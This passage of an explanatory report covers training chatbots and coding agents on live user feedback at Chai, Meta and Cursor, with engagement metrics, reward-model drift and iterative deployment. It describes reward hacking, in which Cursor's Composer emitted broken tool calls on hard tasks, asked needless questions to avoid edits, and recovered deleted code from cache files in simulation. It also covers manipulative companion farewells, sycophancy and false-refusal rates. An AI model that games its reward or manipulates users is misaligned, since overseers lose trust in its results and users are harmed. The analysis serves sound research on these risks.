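Chai, a company whose app offers chatbots that act as friends or fictional characters, had tried something similar on a smaller model. *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes how Chai trained a reward model to predict whether a user would keep talking after a given reply. For each message, the chatbot then wrote several replies, usually four, and sent the one with the highest score. In live tests, conversations were up to 70% longer.

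In a thirty-day test, a reward model that predicted whether the user would accept a reply without asking for a new one raised retention on day 30 by 24.7%, even though it made conversations only 3.6% longer. Another, which predicted only whether the conversation would continue, made conversations 23.6% longer but raised retention by 12.1%. Combining the two targets raised retention the most, by 30.3%. Chai planned to keep retraining both the chatbot and the reward model on the latest conversations, a process it called a "data fly-wheel".

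The choice of signal can also change how a chatbot behaves. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) compared several signals using conversations with BlenderBot, an older public chatbot from Meta. When they selected replies likely to get any response at all, 24.5% were controversial, compared with 17% for the ordinary model, though the samples were small and part of the increase may be chance. More of these replies were also unfriendly, and people did not like them any better than the ordinary model's. When they selected replies likely to get a joyful response of at least five words, only 8.5% were controversial, and people preferred them to the ordinary model's. Pang and colleagues suggested that releasing the new model and collecting feedback again could correct such side effects, but they did not try it.

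### What Meta measured

Meta measures engagement in two ways. *Breadth* is the average share of days on which people use the characters. If $Y_{i,d}$ is 1 when user $i$ engages on day $d$ and 0 otherwise, then for $n$ users over $D$ days

$$\text{breadth}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D}Y_{i,d}.$$

*Depth* is the average amount of activity among people who use the characters at all. If $S_i$ is a user's total activity during the test, such as the number of messages she sends, then

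$$\text{depth}=\frac{\sum_i S_i}{\text{number of users with } S_i>0}.$$

Meta reports the percentage difference in each measure between users of the new version and users of the current one.

Depth can rise even if nobody uses the characters more. Suppose that, of four users, the first chats every day for a week and sends 60 messages, the second chats on two days and sends 10, the third chats once and sends 2, and the fourth never chats. Breadth is 10 out of 28 possible user-days, or 36%, and depth is 24 messages per active user. If a new version makes the third user stop chatting and changes nothing else, depth rises to 35 while breadth falls to 32%, so it is safer to read the two together.

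### One round of training

Each round starts with recent conversations, some from users and some from Meta's internal tests of the characters. Meta filters these for privacy and safety. Trained annotators then compare possible replies, both in existing conversations and in their own chats with the model. They mainly choose the more engaging reply, but they also flag replies that break a character's instructions and sometimes rewrite them.

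Meta trains its main reward models on these choices. It also trained models on two signals from users, whether they continue the conversation and whether they give a thumbs-up. In a small study, both agreed closely with the annotators' reward model about which versions were better. Meta still judged them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning. For example, users often leave a useful clarifying question unrated and give a thumbs-up to the final answer, so a model trained on thumbs learns to favour long answers over clarifying questions. Users also tend to react when saying goodbye, which favours flattery and farewells. Han and colleagues had found the same problem with heart reactions on Meta's general assistant.

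The next version starts from Llama 3.1, a general model with 70 billion parameters. As with Llama 2, Meta uses rejection sampling. For each prompt, it picks the most suitable of several candidate models to write replies, and the new version learns to imitate the highest-scoring reply if its score is high enough. The two user signals help rank these replies. This affects the model less than using the signals as a reward would, but it still trains the model towards replies that score well on them. Meta then uses a small amount of DPO for urgent fixes to safety and style, followed by reinforcement learning against the annotators' reward model.

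Restarting from Llama should limit the build-up of errors, as it did in the simulated test by Wolf and colleagues. But habits can still pass from one version to the next through the replies the new version imitates. The KL penalty is also looser than it would be with a fixed reference, because Meta compares the model with a running average that includes checkpoints from the current training run.

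Before release, Meta runs standard benchmarks, automatic safety checks and tests by people trying to provoke bad behaviour. In the live test, Meta typically sends 10% of traffic to the new version and 10% to the current one, then compares the two groups after seven days. This test measures how often people come back and how much they write. Annotators only choose between single replies, and Meta relies on those choices to predict both measures.

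### Eight versions tested on users

The table gives the results for the eight versions released after launch. An asterisk means the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The last two columns show how often the reward model preferred the new version's reply to the previous version's, where 50% would mean no difference.

| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, user conversations | Win rate, internal conversations |
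|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 19 Aug 2024 | −0.4% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | 11 Sep | +1.7%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | 30 Sep | +2.1%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | 25 Oct | +4.5%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 25 Nov | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | 5 Jan 2025 | +2.1%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
| 14 | 14 Feb | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | 25 Mar | +0.4% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

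Meta says that seven of the eight versions raised engagement. This is true of breadth and depth separately, since breadth fell only with version 8 and depth only with version 12. Four versions clearly raised both.

Some of the gain came from pictures rather than better conversation. Version 9 was the first to create pictures on request, and in Meta's test this feature raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version, as much as version 9's whole gain. Version 10 also began adding pictures without being asked, which Meta calls the main reason for its improvement. If version 13's test compared it with version 12, a few points of its 19.4% gain only made up for what version 12 had lost.

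If every effect lasted and the effects multiplied, the eight updates would have raised breadth by about 21% and depth by about 74%. That is a generous estimate, because each update was tested for only one week, and people may try out a new version and then lose interest. Meta's chart shows that total engagement rose over the period, but Meta says model updates were not the only cause.

The results before launch were more modest. People preferred each new version to the previous one between 50.2% and 52.5% of the time. The reward model's figure was higher for every version, between 53.6% and 57.6%. Meta reported no such human comparisons after launch, when it could test on users instead.

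### Version 12

Version 12 looked like the biggest improvement when the reward model scored it on user conversations, where it beat its predecessor 70.7% of the time. On internal conversations it won only 43.7% of the time, which suggested it was worse. In the live test, depth fell by 2.9%, consistent with the internal result. This was the only clear loss among the eight versions, and breadth hardly changed.

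Meta concluded that it had overoptimised, meaning that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that scored highly on user conversations but that the reward model had too little data to judge. The split between the scores supports this explanation, since a real improvement should have raised both. It is less clear what the two scores compare, because Meta describes them in one place as results on two sets of conversations and in another as results from reward models trained on two sets.

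Meta also says that emoji use surged in versions 11 and 12, and that it reduced this by changing the annotators' guidelines and the training data. Its table of results doesn't show the surge. The share of replies with emoji was 20.2% in version 10, 15.9% in version 11 and 16.7% in version 12, all below the 27.8% in version 1. Meta may have seen the surge on different prompts from those used for the table. The table has no figures for later versions, so the published numbers don't confirm the later drop either.

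After this failure, Meta adopted a rule that the reward model's win rate should stay below 65%, and ideally around 60%. Meta says versions 13 to 15 complied, but version 14 had a win rate of 68.1% on user conversations. A strict limit would have blocked two of the most successful releases: version 14, which raised breadth more than any other version, and version 11, which had a win rate of 66.5% and raised depth by 18.2%.

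Among the seven versions other than version 12, a higher win rate on user conversations almost always went with a larger gain in breadth (rank correlation 0.93). The gap between the two win rates may therefore be a better warning than a high value of either one. The gap was 27 points for version 12, 11 for version 14 and 3 for version 11. But Meta has had only one clear failure, which is too few to set a reliable threshold for either measure.

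### Reward models that were soon out of date

In Meta's tests, its reward models predicted annotators' later choices little better than chance. The following table covers choices that annotators made while chatting. Each row is a reward model trained on all the data up to the date shown, and each column is a batch of those choices from late 2024.

| Trained on data up to | 23 Sep batch | 18 Oct batch | 18 Nov batch | 29 Dec batch |
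|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 Sep | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| 18 Oct | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| 18 Nov | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| 29 Dec | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

The September model got 50.3% of October's choices right. The next model, whose training set included October's data, got 64.4%. Accuracy dropped less for replies to existing conversations, from about 72–74% on the newest batch in training to 56–62% on later batches.

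Noise in the labels is one possible explanation, since annotators often disagree about what is engaging. Suppose a reward model matches the annotators' real preference with probability $a$, and a recorded choice differs from that preference with probability $\varepsilon$. The model will then match the recorded choices with probability

$$a(1-\varepsilon)+(1-a)\varepsilon=\tfrac12+\big(a-\tfrac12\big)(1-2\varepsilon).$$

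Noise in the labels can't explain why the October model did so much better than the September model on the same batch, because it shrinks both scores' distances from 50% by the same factor. If 20% of October's labels were wrong, the October model's 64.4% would correspond to 74% agreement with the real preference, and the September model's 50.3% would correspond to 50.5%.

Disagreement among annotators makes progress harder to see. Meta had three people label each pair in a separate set. When accuracy was measured against the choices of one randomly selected annotator, training raised a reward model's score from 59.0% to at most 60.2%. On pairs where all three annotators agreed, accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.0%.

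The annotators' standards may also have changed, but the first column of the table is evidence against a large change. The December model predicted September's choices better than the September model had. If annotators had come to like what they previously disliked, the later labels should have made those predictions worse. Meta kept its guidelines largely the same throughout, which probably helped keep their standards stable. The benefit of having more data could still hide a modest shift.

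The reward model's accuracy most likely fell because the replies changed. Each new version had learned to write what the reward model scored highly, so two of its replies would often both have the qualities the reward model could detect. Annotators then had to choose between them on some other basis. Anthropic had seen a milder form of this when its reward models became less accurate on pairs of high-scoring replies. In live chats, a recent model also wrote the earlier replies, which would explain why accuracy fell further there.

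The table cannot show whether users' tastes changed, because users did not supply the labels. Users may also have changed what they talked about, which would make an old reward model less accurate too. Meta could separate these causes by asking its current annotators to judge the September pairs again and having an old model answer new conversations, but it reports neither test.

A different experiment does show that recent conversations are useful for training the chatbot itself. Meta trained two copies of a model with reinforcement learning, one on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions. In a live test, the first copy had 10.6% more depth and 1.6% more breadth than the second. This is good evidence for repeating the outer loop, and it comes from real users rather than a simulated rater. It also means that a developer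 who wants to keep raising engagement has to keep collecting people's conversations.

### Does the process correct itself?

Meta argues that its process corrects itself as long as the developer monitors it closely, because a fault that appears in one version goes away within a few more. Its best example is false refusals, in which the model declines a harmless request. In internal conversations, the rate rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, then fell back below 17.0% with version 10, three and a half months later. In user conversations, Meta's table shows the rate falling from 48.8% in version 9 to 14.9% in version 14, then rising to 20.4% in version 15. Meta's text gives much lower figures for user conversations, so the exact improvement is uncertain, but it is large in both the table and the text.

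Meta's engineers had to fix other faults individually. The model overused "OMG", "LOL" and "mind blown", so they wrote a program that removed such phrases from the training data, and repetition in live conversations fell by 60%. The model also answered many Hindi speakers in English. The engineers collected examples of this failure and extra comparisons to correct the reward model's bias towards English, which cut the failure rate on a difficult test from 75% to 1.5%. Repeated releases helped them find these faults, but they still had to notice each one and decide that it mattered.

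The loop can strengthen a habit even when the reward model cannot reward it directly. In one experiment, Meta removed all emoji from replies before the reward model scored them, but the average number of emoji per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. Meta attributes the increase to the model copying the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Since those messages come from previous versions, one version's habits become part of the prompts that train the next. The reward model may also have favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with emoji.

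A developer can also watch a measure decline for months and accept it because the main objective doesn't depend on it. On MBPP, a test of simple programming, the score fell from 70.0% in version 8 to 55.8% in version 14, while the original Llama model scored 86.0%. Several other benchmarks held steady or improved, and few people ask a companion character to write code, so Meta had little reason to reverse the decline.

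### What a week of engagement leaves out

Meta's results include no measure of emotional reliance, loneliness or users' wellbeing, and the live tests follow users for no longer than a week. The process can correct harms of this kind only if they also reduce engagement within seven days or affect one of the other measures. If such a harm increases engagement, it appears as a success in the live test.

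Research on other companion apps shows how this could happen. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) examined 1,200 farewells on six popular apps, none of them Meta's. The chatbots answered 37% of them with a manipulative message, such as one that made the user feel guilty for leaving or hinted at a secret. In experiments with 3,300 American adults, such messages led to up to 14 times more activity after the goodbye. The effect came from anger and curiosity, not enjoyment. The messages also made people more likely to say they would stop using the app, so a short test could count the extra activity and miss the later departures. Meta's depth measure would count an angry reply the same as a happy one, though its results contain no evidence that its characters manipulate users in this way.

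Meta tracks the tone of the characters' replies. The share with positive sentiment rose from 47.3% in version 1 to 63.0% in version 8, which Meta interprets as replies becoming more uplifting and supportive. The table has no values after version 8, so most of the measured rise came before the public launch and cannot be a response to users' behaviour after it. Annotators were already choosing the more engaging replies by then, and they may have liked warmer ones.

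A warmer tone could be an improvement, since many people come to a companion for comfort. It could also be sycophancy, which Meta did not measure. If a user tells a character that all her friends are against her and it warmly agrees, the reply would probably count as positive. It would also do well on two of Meta's other measures, of whether the model is cooperative and whether it avoids preaching. All three measures would improve whether the model stopped lecturing people for no reason or stopped disagreeing with them. Han and colleagues found that training Meta's assistant for hearts made it more cheerful. It used more exclamation marks and asked about half as many follow-up questions. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, the uses closest to those of the characters.

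Meta has a reasonable case for measuring engagement. It wants the characters to have social value, and people are unlikely to get much from a companion that bores them or falls out of character. The share of replies that broke a character's instructions fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8. Meta also kept users' clicks out of the main reward, rejected unsafe prompts and replies automatically, and published a failure that it could have left out. These safeguards protect against unsafe content and the exploitation of errors in the reward model, but they don't address the possibility that users will find it too hard to stop talking to a safe, well-written character.

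Reporting on Meta's managers suggests that the goal of engagement also conflicted with limits on what the characters could say. A letter from the Office of Senator Schatz (2025) cites reports that the company's leaders thought safety measures had made its chatbots "boring". According to Futurism, citing the Wall Street Journal, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg wanted the chatbots to use people's profile data to keep conversations going. A Reuters story, carried by DZRH News as *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), says he approved minors' access to companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions. The story relies on internal documents filed in a lawsuit by New Mexico. In a reply quoted in Daring Fireball's *Meta’s Response to Reuters Report on ‘Romance AI Chatbots’ for Teenagers* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the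 same documents show that Zuckerberg wanted to block sexually explicit conversations with young people.

These accounts concern product policy and do not show that training for engagement caused any harmful conversation. They matter here because someone has to decide which refusals are false and which are necessary, and the answer may depend on the user's age. Meta's engagement results do not separate teenagers from adults. In January 2026 the company suspended teenagers' access to the characters worldwide while it built a new version with parental controls, according to Social Media Today's *Meta Bans Teen Access to AI Bot Characters*. Magyar Nemzet reported that the court in the New Mexico case later held Meta liable for endangering children's safety.

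## Cursor's coding agent: retraining every five hours

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, retrains its coding agent as often as every five hours and takes the reward directly from what users do. Meta, by contrast, released a new version of its companion characters every three to six weeks and kept users' clicks out of the main reward. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026 and renamed the editor Grok Build on 30 November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). All the figures on Cursor's live training come from the company itself.

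### Tab and the value of no suggestion

Tab was the first model Cursor trained on feedback from live users. It predicts a programmer's next change as she types, and she presses the Tab key to accept the suggestion. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor has a very large record of what people accept and reject. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how the company trains on this record.

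Unwanted suggestions are distracting, and sometimes nobody could guess what the programmer will do next. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, had dealt with this by using a separate small model to score each situation and hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor wanted Tab itself to learn when to suggest nothing. In the company's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and no suggestion 0. If the programmer would accept with probability $p$, showing the suggestion earns on average

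$$0.75p-0.25(1-p)=p-0.25,$$

so it beats showing nothing exactly when $p$ is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size and of jumps to other places in the code.

Unlike standard RLHF, this method doesn't need a reward model, because the keypress is the reward. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes a similar set-up for Continue, an open-source coding tool, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user hasn't pressed Tab within ten seconds.

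Cursor trains Tab with a *policy gradient* method, which makes high-reward actions more likely and low-reward actions less likely. The method needs on-policy data, meaning data produced by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new model and watch how people respond. One round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the 28% is a relative increase and the number of requests stayed the same, the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, since $0.79\times1.28\approx1.01$. Removing 21% of the old model's suggestions, all of which users would have rejected, would have raised its acceptance rate by 27%. Tab may therefore have mainly learned when to suggest nothing, as the reward was designed to teach it.

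### One round of Composer's training

Composer, which Cursor introduced in October 2025, carries out written requests by reading files, running commands and changing code across a project. Cursor trains it mostly in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (March 2026), Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explained that the company added live training because the person directing the work is harder to simulate than a programmer's computer, which is fairly easy. A model can also sometimes detect that an environment is fake and try tricks there that it doesn't use in production, according to Federico Cassano of Cursor in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*.

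A live round starts when Cursor releases a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) to users of Auto, the setting that chooses a model for them. The editor records how they respond, and Cursor turns billions of tokens (small pieces of text) from these sessions into rewards. It then updates the model's parameters and runs tests, including CursorBench, which uses tasks from its engineers' work. If nothing has become significantly worse, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, about five hours after the round began.

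The short cycle keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Even then, the reward is noisy, and Cursor needs large batches to make progress. Jackson and colleagues expect older data would make training harder and overoptimisation more likely.

Each round appears to continue from the checkpoint users have just tried, which was the least reliable option in the simulation by Wolf and colleagues. Cursor presumably changes the model much less in each round than they did, so its training is closer to the many short steps in the calculation by Gao and colleagues. A bias that most users share could still build up over hundreds of rounds, and Cursor has not published how far the model drifts over that many rounds.

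### Kept code as a reward

Composer gives the user one answer, and Cursor infers its quality from what the user does next, whereas a rater in standard RLHF says which of two answers she prefers. In a post about testing its agent, Cursor defines "Keep Rate" as the share of the agent's code that is still in the project after fixed intervals. Cursor also has a language model read the user's replies, where a request for the next feature is a good sign and a pasted error message is a bad one.

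Cursor uses these measures in A/B tests and has not said whether the training reward is the same. In the tests it reports for Composer 1.5, live training made edits 2.28% more likely to persist and dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less likely. If the change in edits is relative and 70% persisted before (an invented figure), 71.6% would persist afterward. Live training also cut waiting time by 10.3%, which may explain some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Cursor gives no sample sizes or margins of error. If the measures resemble the reward, the results also have the same weakness as OpenAI's A/B test.

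Still, whether users keep the agent's code is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up. A programmer has little reason to keep a function that crashes, even if the agent presented it pleasantly. Cursor also doesn't have to depend on the few users who rate answers.

### Broken tool calls

Composer works through *tool calls*, which are written instructions to the editor, such as to open a file or run a command. Sometimes it writes an invalid call, which the editor cannot carry out. Cursor originally left attempts with invalid calls out of the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

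Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and a task has a 30% chance of success (Cursor hasn't published the real values). A valid attempt then has an expected reward of

$$0.3\times1+0.7\times(-1)=-0.4.$$

A discarded attempt counts as 0, which is better. The same is true of any task with less than a 50% chance of success.

Training never rewarded the broken calls, so it may seem odd that they became more common. Let $b$ be the probability of a broken call on this task, and let $r_b$ and $r_v$ be the average rewards for broken and valid attempts. The expected reward is $b\,r_b+(1-b)\,r_v$. Differentiating this with respect to the log-odds of a broken call gives the direction in which a policy gradient method pushes them:

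$$b(1-b)(r_b-r_v).$$

Discarding broken attempts has the same effect as setting $r_b=0$. With $r_v=-0.4$, the result is positive, so broken calls become more likely. This happens because penalizing valid attempts makes them less likely, which raises the probability of broken ones. On an easy task with an 80% chance of success, $r_v$ is 0.6 and broken calls become less likely. Jackson and colleagues write that Composer "figured out" the trick, but ordinary training would produce this pattern without any plan to cheat.

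The reward had no penalty for broken calls, and Cursor fixed this by including them as negative examples. If a broken call receives a reward of −1, the difference $r_b-r_v$ becomes −0.6 on the hard task, and such calls become rarer. A reward of −0.2 would not be low enough, because a broken call would still earn more on average than a valid attempt on any task with less than a 40% chance of success.

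Other developers seem to have met the same problem with attempts that exceed a length limit. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) cites work by Du and colleagues in which leaving these attempts out of training made outputs lengthen too quickly. In small trials, Cursor saw no benefit from leaving them out, and it kept them in.

### Questions instead of edits

Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made. A bad edit could lower the reward, but Composer wasn't penalized for code it didn't write, so it learned to respond to risky requests with clarifying questions.

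Some of these questions would have been useful. A user who asks Composer to "fix the dates" in a program that stores dates in two formats would probably rather answer a question than undo the wrong change. But when the request is clear, an edit should get a higher reward than a question. Cursor says a quirk in its reward function prevented this, and that the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply without intervention.

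The company doesn't explain the quirk. One reward that would have this effect gives 0 for an edit the user keeps and −1 for one she rejects. If she keeps an edit with probability $p$, its expected reward is $-(1-p)$. Even an edit she has a 95% chance of keeping earns −0.05 on average, while a question earns 0. Tab's example reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, but it avoids this problem because an accepted suggestion earns 0.75.

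The reward neither penalised Composer for leaving clear requests undone nor gave enough credit for good edits to outweigh the risk of making them. Cursor noticed the falling edit rate through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise it, but did not publish the new formula. Too large a bonus for editing would make Composer edit too readily, and the Composer 2 report describes separate tests for ambiguous requests and for questions that Composer should answer without changing the code.

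GitHub's developers decided in advance how often their model should leave code alone. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a fixed mixture of 65,914 examples. About 21% call for no edit, including 2,347 in which the programmer's intention is unclear. The fixed mixture protects against a collapse in editing, but it can't adjust to what users want unless the developers change it.

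### Do users expose cheating?

Both failures are examples of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended work. Jackson and colleagues accept that live training increases this risk, because a model can exploit faults anywhere in the system that collects and scores its data. But they argue that live training also makes cheating easier to detect. In a simulation, cheating only raises the score, whereas real users have work to finish and will object. Each exploit is therefore a "bug report" that helps Cursor improve the training.

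Cursor adds that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want. In its two examples, the reward didn't. Cursor also says it caught the unnecessary questions through its own monitoring rather than through complaints, but it doesn't say how it found the broken calls.

Monitoring can catch cheating in simulations too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, from May 2026, describes two examples. In one simulated task, the model had to rebuild a feature that Cursor had removed from a project, and it recovered part of a deleted function's definition from a leftover cache file. In another, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor caught both with monitoring tools, without any users. Live use still has one clear advantage, because real people don't reward a trick that works only in a fake environment.

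Cursor's argument works best when a failure soon becomes obvious, as with a program that won't start. A simple model shows what happens otherwise. Suppose a share $q$ of edits have a flaw, users notice and remove a flawed edit with probability $v$ while Cursor is measuring, and they keep everything else. The share of edits they keep is

$$1-qv.$$

With $q=20\%$ and $v=80\%$, users keep 84% of edits. Halving either the number of flaws or the chance that users notice them raises this to 92%, so both changes increase a reward for kept edits equally. The programs in the experiment by Wen and colleagues had this kind of problem.

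Most of Composer's feedback arrives within an hour of an edit. But a security hole may go unnoticed until someone exploits it, and code that is hard to maintain causes trouble only when someone has to change it. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these slower effects by comparing 806 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor with 1,380 similar projects. In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this gain was gone after two months. Warnings from an automated code checker rose by 30% and code complexity rose by 42%, and both stayed high. A further analysis suggested that the extra warnings and complexity slowed later work.

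The study cannot show what Composer's live training does. Its data end in August 2025, before the first Composer model, and the Cursor users it covered could choose models from several companies. It also inferred adoption from configuration files, which don't show how much anyone used Cursor. But it does show that people can keep code for months while its problems accumulate. At five hours a round, Cursor could release nearly 300 new checkpoints in two months.

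The evidence on security is weaker. He and colleagues count security issues only as part of the total warnings, and they say earlier experiments gave mixed results on whether AI assistants make programmers' code less secure. Neither their study nor Cursor's published measures cover programmers' skills. A programmer who gradually stops checking the agent's work would lower $v$ and so raise the share of code she keeps. Users may also misjudge how much the tools help them. He and colleagues cite a controlled study in which tools from early 2025, including Cursor, did not make experienced open-source developers faster, possibly in part because the developers were too optimistic about them.

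Cursor could respond by rewarding maintainable code directly. It already uses extra rewards for coding style in Composer's simulated training and tests code quality separately. But it is hard to find a measure of maintainability that a model can't easily exploit. Jackson and colleagues mention that a model may split code into needlessly small functions to get a better complexity score.

### Longer tasks

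Cursor expects agents to work more in the background and return to the user only every few hours. Feedback would then be rarer, but Jackson and colleagues think it would also be clearer, because the user would judge a finished piece of work instead of a single edit. She could, for example, run the whole program and discover that two changes that each looked fine don't work together.

A single reward for hours of work gives little information about which step went wrong. In the Composer 2.5 post, Cursor gives the example of a model that calls a nonexistent tool once among hundreds of valid calls. The mistake barely affects the final reward. In simulated training, Cursor now inserts a hint at the point of the mistake, such as a list of the available tools. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to its next words, and Cursor trains the model to produce similar probabilities without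 it. This helps only with mistakes Cursor can already identify.

The company is also exploring versions of Composer trained for particular organisations. These could learn a team's conventions, which a general model would miss. They would also depend more on how that team reviews the agent's work. If a team rarely checks for security flaws, its feedback would do little to train the agent to avoid them.

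## Model outputs that return as training text

When a programmer keeps code that Composer wrote, Cursor can turn her choice into a reward. If she also publishes the project, another company may collect the code and train its own model to imitate it, without anyone rating it. That company has no record of her choice, but the choice still affects the training, because she probably would not have published code that didn't work.

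The web is the largest source of training text, and language models now write a good part of it. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran two AI-writing detectors on a sample of 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected for the detectors' errors. They estimate that by August 2026 about 24% of pages contained text that a language model had written or edited, and that this share had grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the few hundred most central ones, so a developer that favours well-connected sites would collect less AI text. They did not measure how much AI text ends up in any model's training data.

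### Five generations of a planning model

In *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when each version of a model learns from outputs of earlier versions that someone chose to keep. This already happens outside the laboratory. They point out that OpenAI trained GPT-3.5 on web text that included passages people had generated with GPT-3 and decided to share.

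The researchers used Qwen3 4B, a small open model, and three kinds of puzzle, with 1,000 tasks of each kind. Blocksworld involves rearranging stacks of blocks. In Rovers, robots on Mars have to collect samples, take photographs and send back the results. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes to marked places in a maze and can't pull them, so a box in a corner may be stuck for good. For each task, the model reasoned in writing and then gave a plan as a list of steps. A program stood in for the user and checked whether the plan worked.

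Corrêa and colleagues discarded every failed attempt. When several attempts at the same task succeeded, including attempts by earlier generations, they kept the one with the shortest plan, breaking ties by the shortest reasoning. They trained the next generation to imitate the attempts they kept, and repeated this to produce five new generations. Each one started from the original Qwen model, so earlier generations could influence it only through their text.

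The table gives the average number of tasks solved out of 1,000. The last column counts only tasks that a generation solved in all three runs of the experiment.

| Puzzle | Original model | Generation 1 | Generation 3 | Generation 5 | Solved in all runs, original → generation 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 52.0 | 109.6 | 148.6 | 154.0 | 5 → 38 |
| Rovers | 41.0 | 131.0 | 206.6 | 205.6 | 1 → 105 |
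| Sokoban | 32.6 | 58.0 | 80.0 | 96.6 | 9 → 60 |

Later generations also found longer plans. In Blocksworld, most of the original model's plans had at most 20 steps, while the fifth generation found many longer ones, with up to 35. This suggests the model learned more than how to format its answers. Its written reasoning did not become much longer.

To test how much selection mattered, Corrêa and colleagues also ran Blocksworld without it, training on failed attempts as well as successful ones. The fifth generation solved only 79 tasks, although it had trained on 4,017 attempts instead of 356. They think this smaller gain came from a better grasp of the puzzle's notation and instructions.

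The researchers tested each generation on the same tasks that had supplied its training data, so a model could succeed by repeating a memorised solution. Memorisation does not seem to have helped very reliably, though. Since the researchers kept at most one attempt per task, the 356 attempts they kept should have covered 356 different Blocksworld tasks, and the fifth generation solved fewer than half that many. The test still doesn't show how well the models would do on new puzzles.

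### Selection as a hidden reward

Nobody in this experiment wrote a reward function. Corrêa and colleagues nonetheless prove that keeping some answers and imitating them is a form of reinforcement learning. Let $R(y)$ be 1 if someone keeps answer $y$ and 0 otherwise. Leaving out the prompt to shorten the notation, the expected reward is

$$J=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y).$$

The gradient, written $\nabla$, is the direction in which to change the model's parameters so that a quantity rises fastest. Since $\nabla\pi(y)=\pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)$,

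$$\nabla J=\sum_y \pi(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y).$$

If the model writes $N$ answers and people keep $N_+$ of them, a developer can estimate this as

$$\nabla J\approx\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{kept}}\nabla\log\pi(y_i)=\frac{N_+}{N}\;\nabla\Big[\frac{1}{N_+}\sum_{\text{kept}}\log\pi(y_i)\Big].$$

Imitation training increases the expression in square brackets, which is the average log-probability of the kept answers. Reinforcement learning therefore changes the model in the same direction as imitation training, and only the size of the step differs. If people keep 52 answers out of 1,000, the reinforcement learning step is 5.2% as large as the imitation step. The discarded answers add nothing to the sum, so the developer does not need to see them.

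The match is this simple only when the answers come from the model in training. If a share $\lambda$ of the kept answers comes from an older version, imitation has the same effect as giving each kept answer a reward proportional to

$$(1-\lambda)+\lambda\,\frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}{\pi(y)}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, an answer that the older version gave twice as often as the current one gets a reward of 1.5, compared with 1 for an answer that both give equally often. Training on old web text therefore reinforces the habits of older models, as long as people liked the results enough to keep them. The experiment fits the theorem only roughly, because keeping the shortest plan makes an answer's reward depend on which other answers were available.

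With real users, the developer may not know what the hidden reward favours. Someone who asks a chatbot how to pick a lock and gets a refusal has little to publish, while someone who gets clear instructions may post them. Web text would then contain many more answers than refusals, and the next model would become more willing to answer by imitating it. People also post refusals that they find absurd, so the effect could be the reverse. Corrêa and colleagues warn that such a reward may directly oppose the developer's safety training, and that the influence of a biased or malicious selector could build up over generations.

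They tested neither danger. Their program selected only for correct, short plans, and they did not measure how safely the models behaved. Developers can also repeat safety training on each new version, which might restore the lost refusals. But in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, adding safety data barely reduced the harmful behavior models had learned from user ratings, which gives some reason to doubt that this would work.

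### How selection reduces variety

People choose which pictures or stories to share by taste, which is harder to define than whether a plan is correct. For example, users of the image generator Midjourney get four pictures for each request and can ask for a larger version of one. The public dataset JourneyDB collects these enlarged pictures, so it contains only images that somebody picked. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens when each new model trains on the outputs people picked from the previous one.

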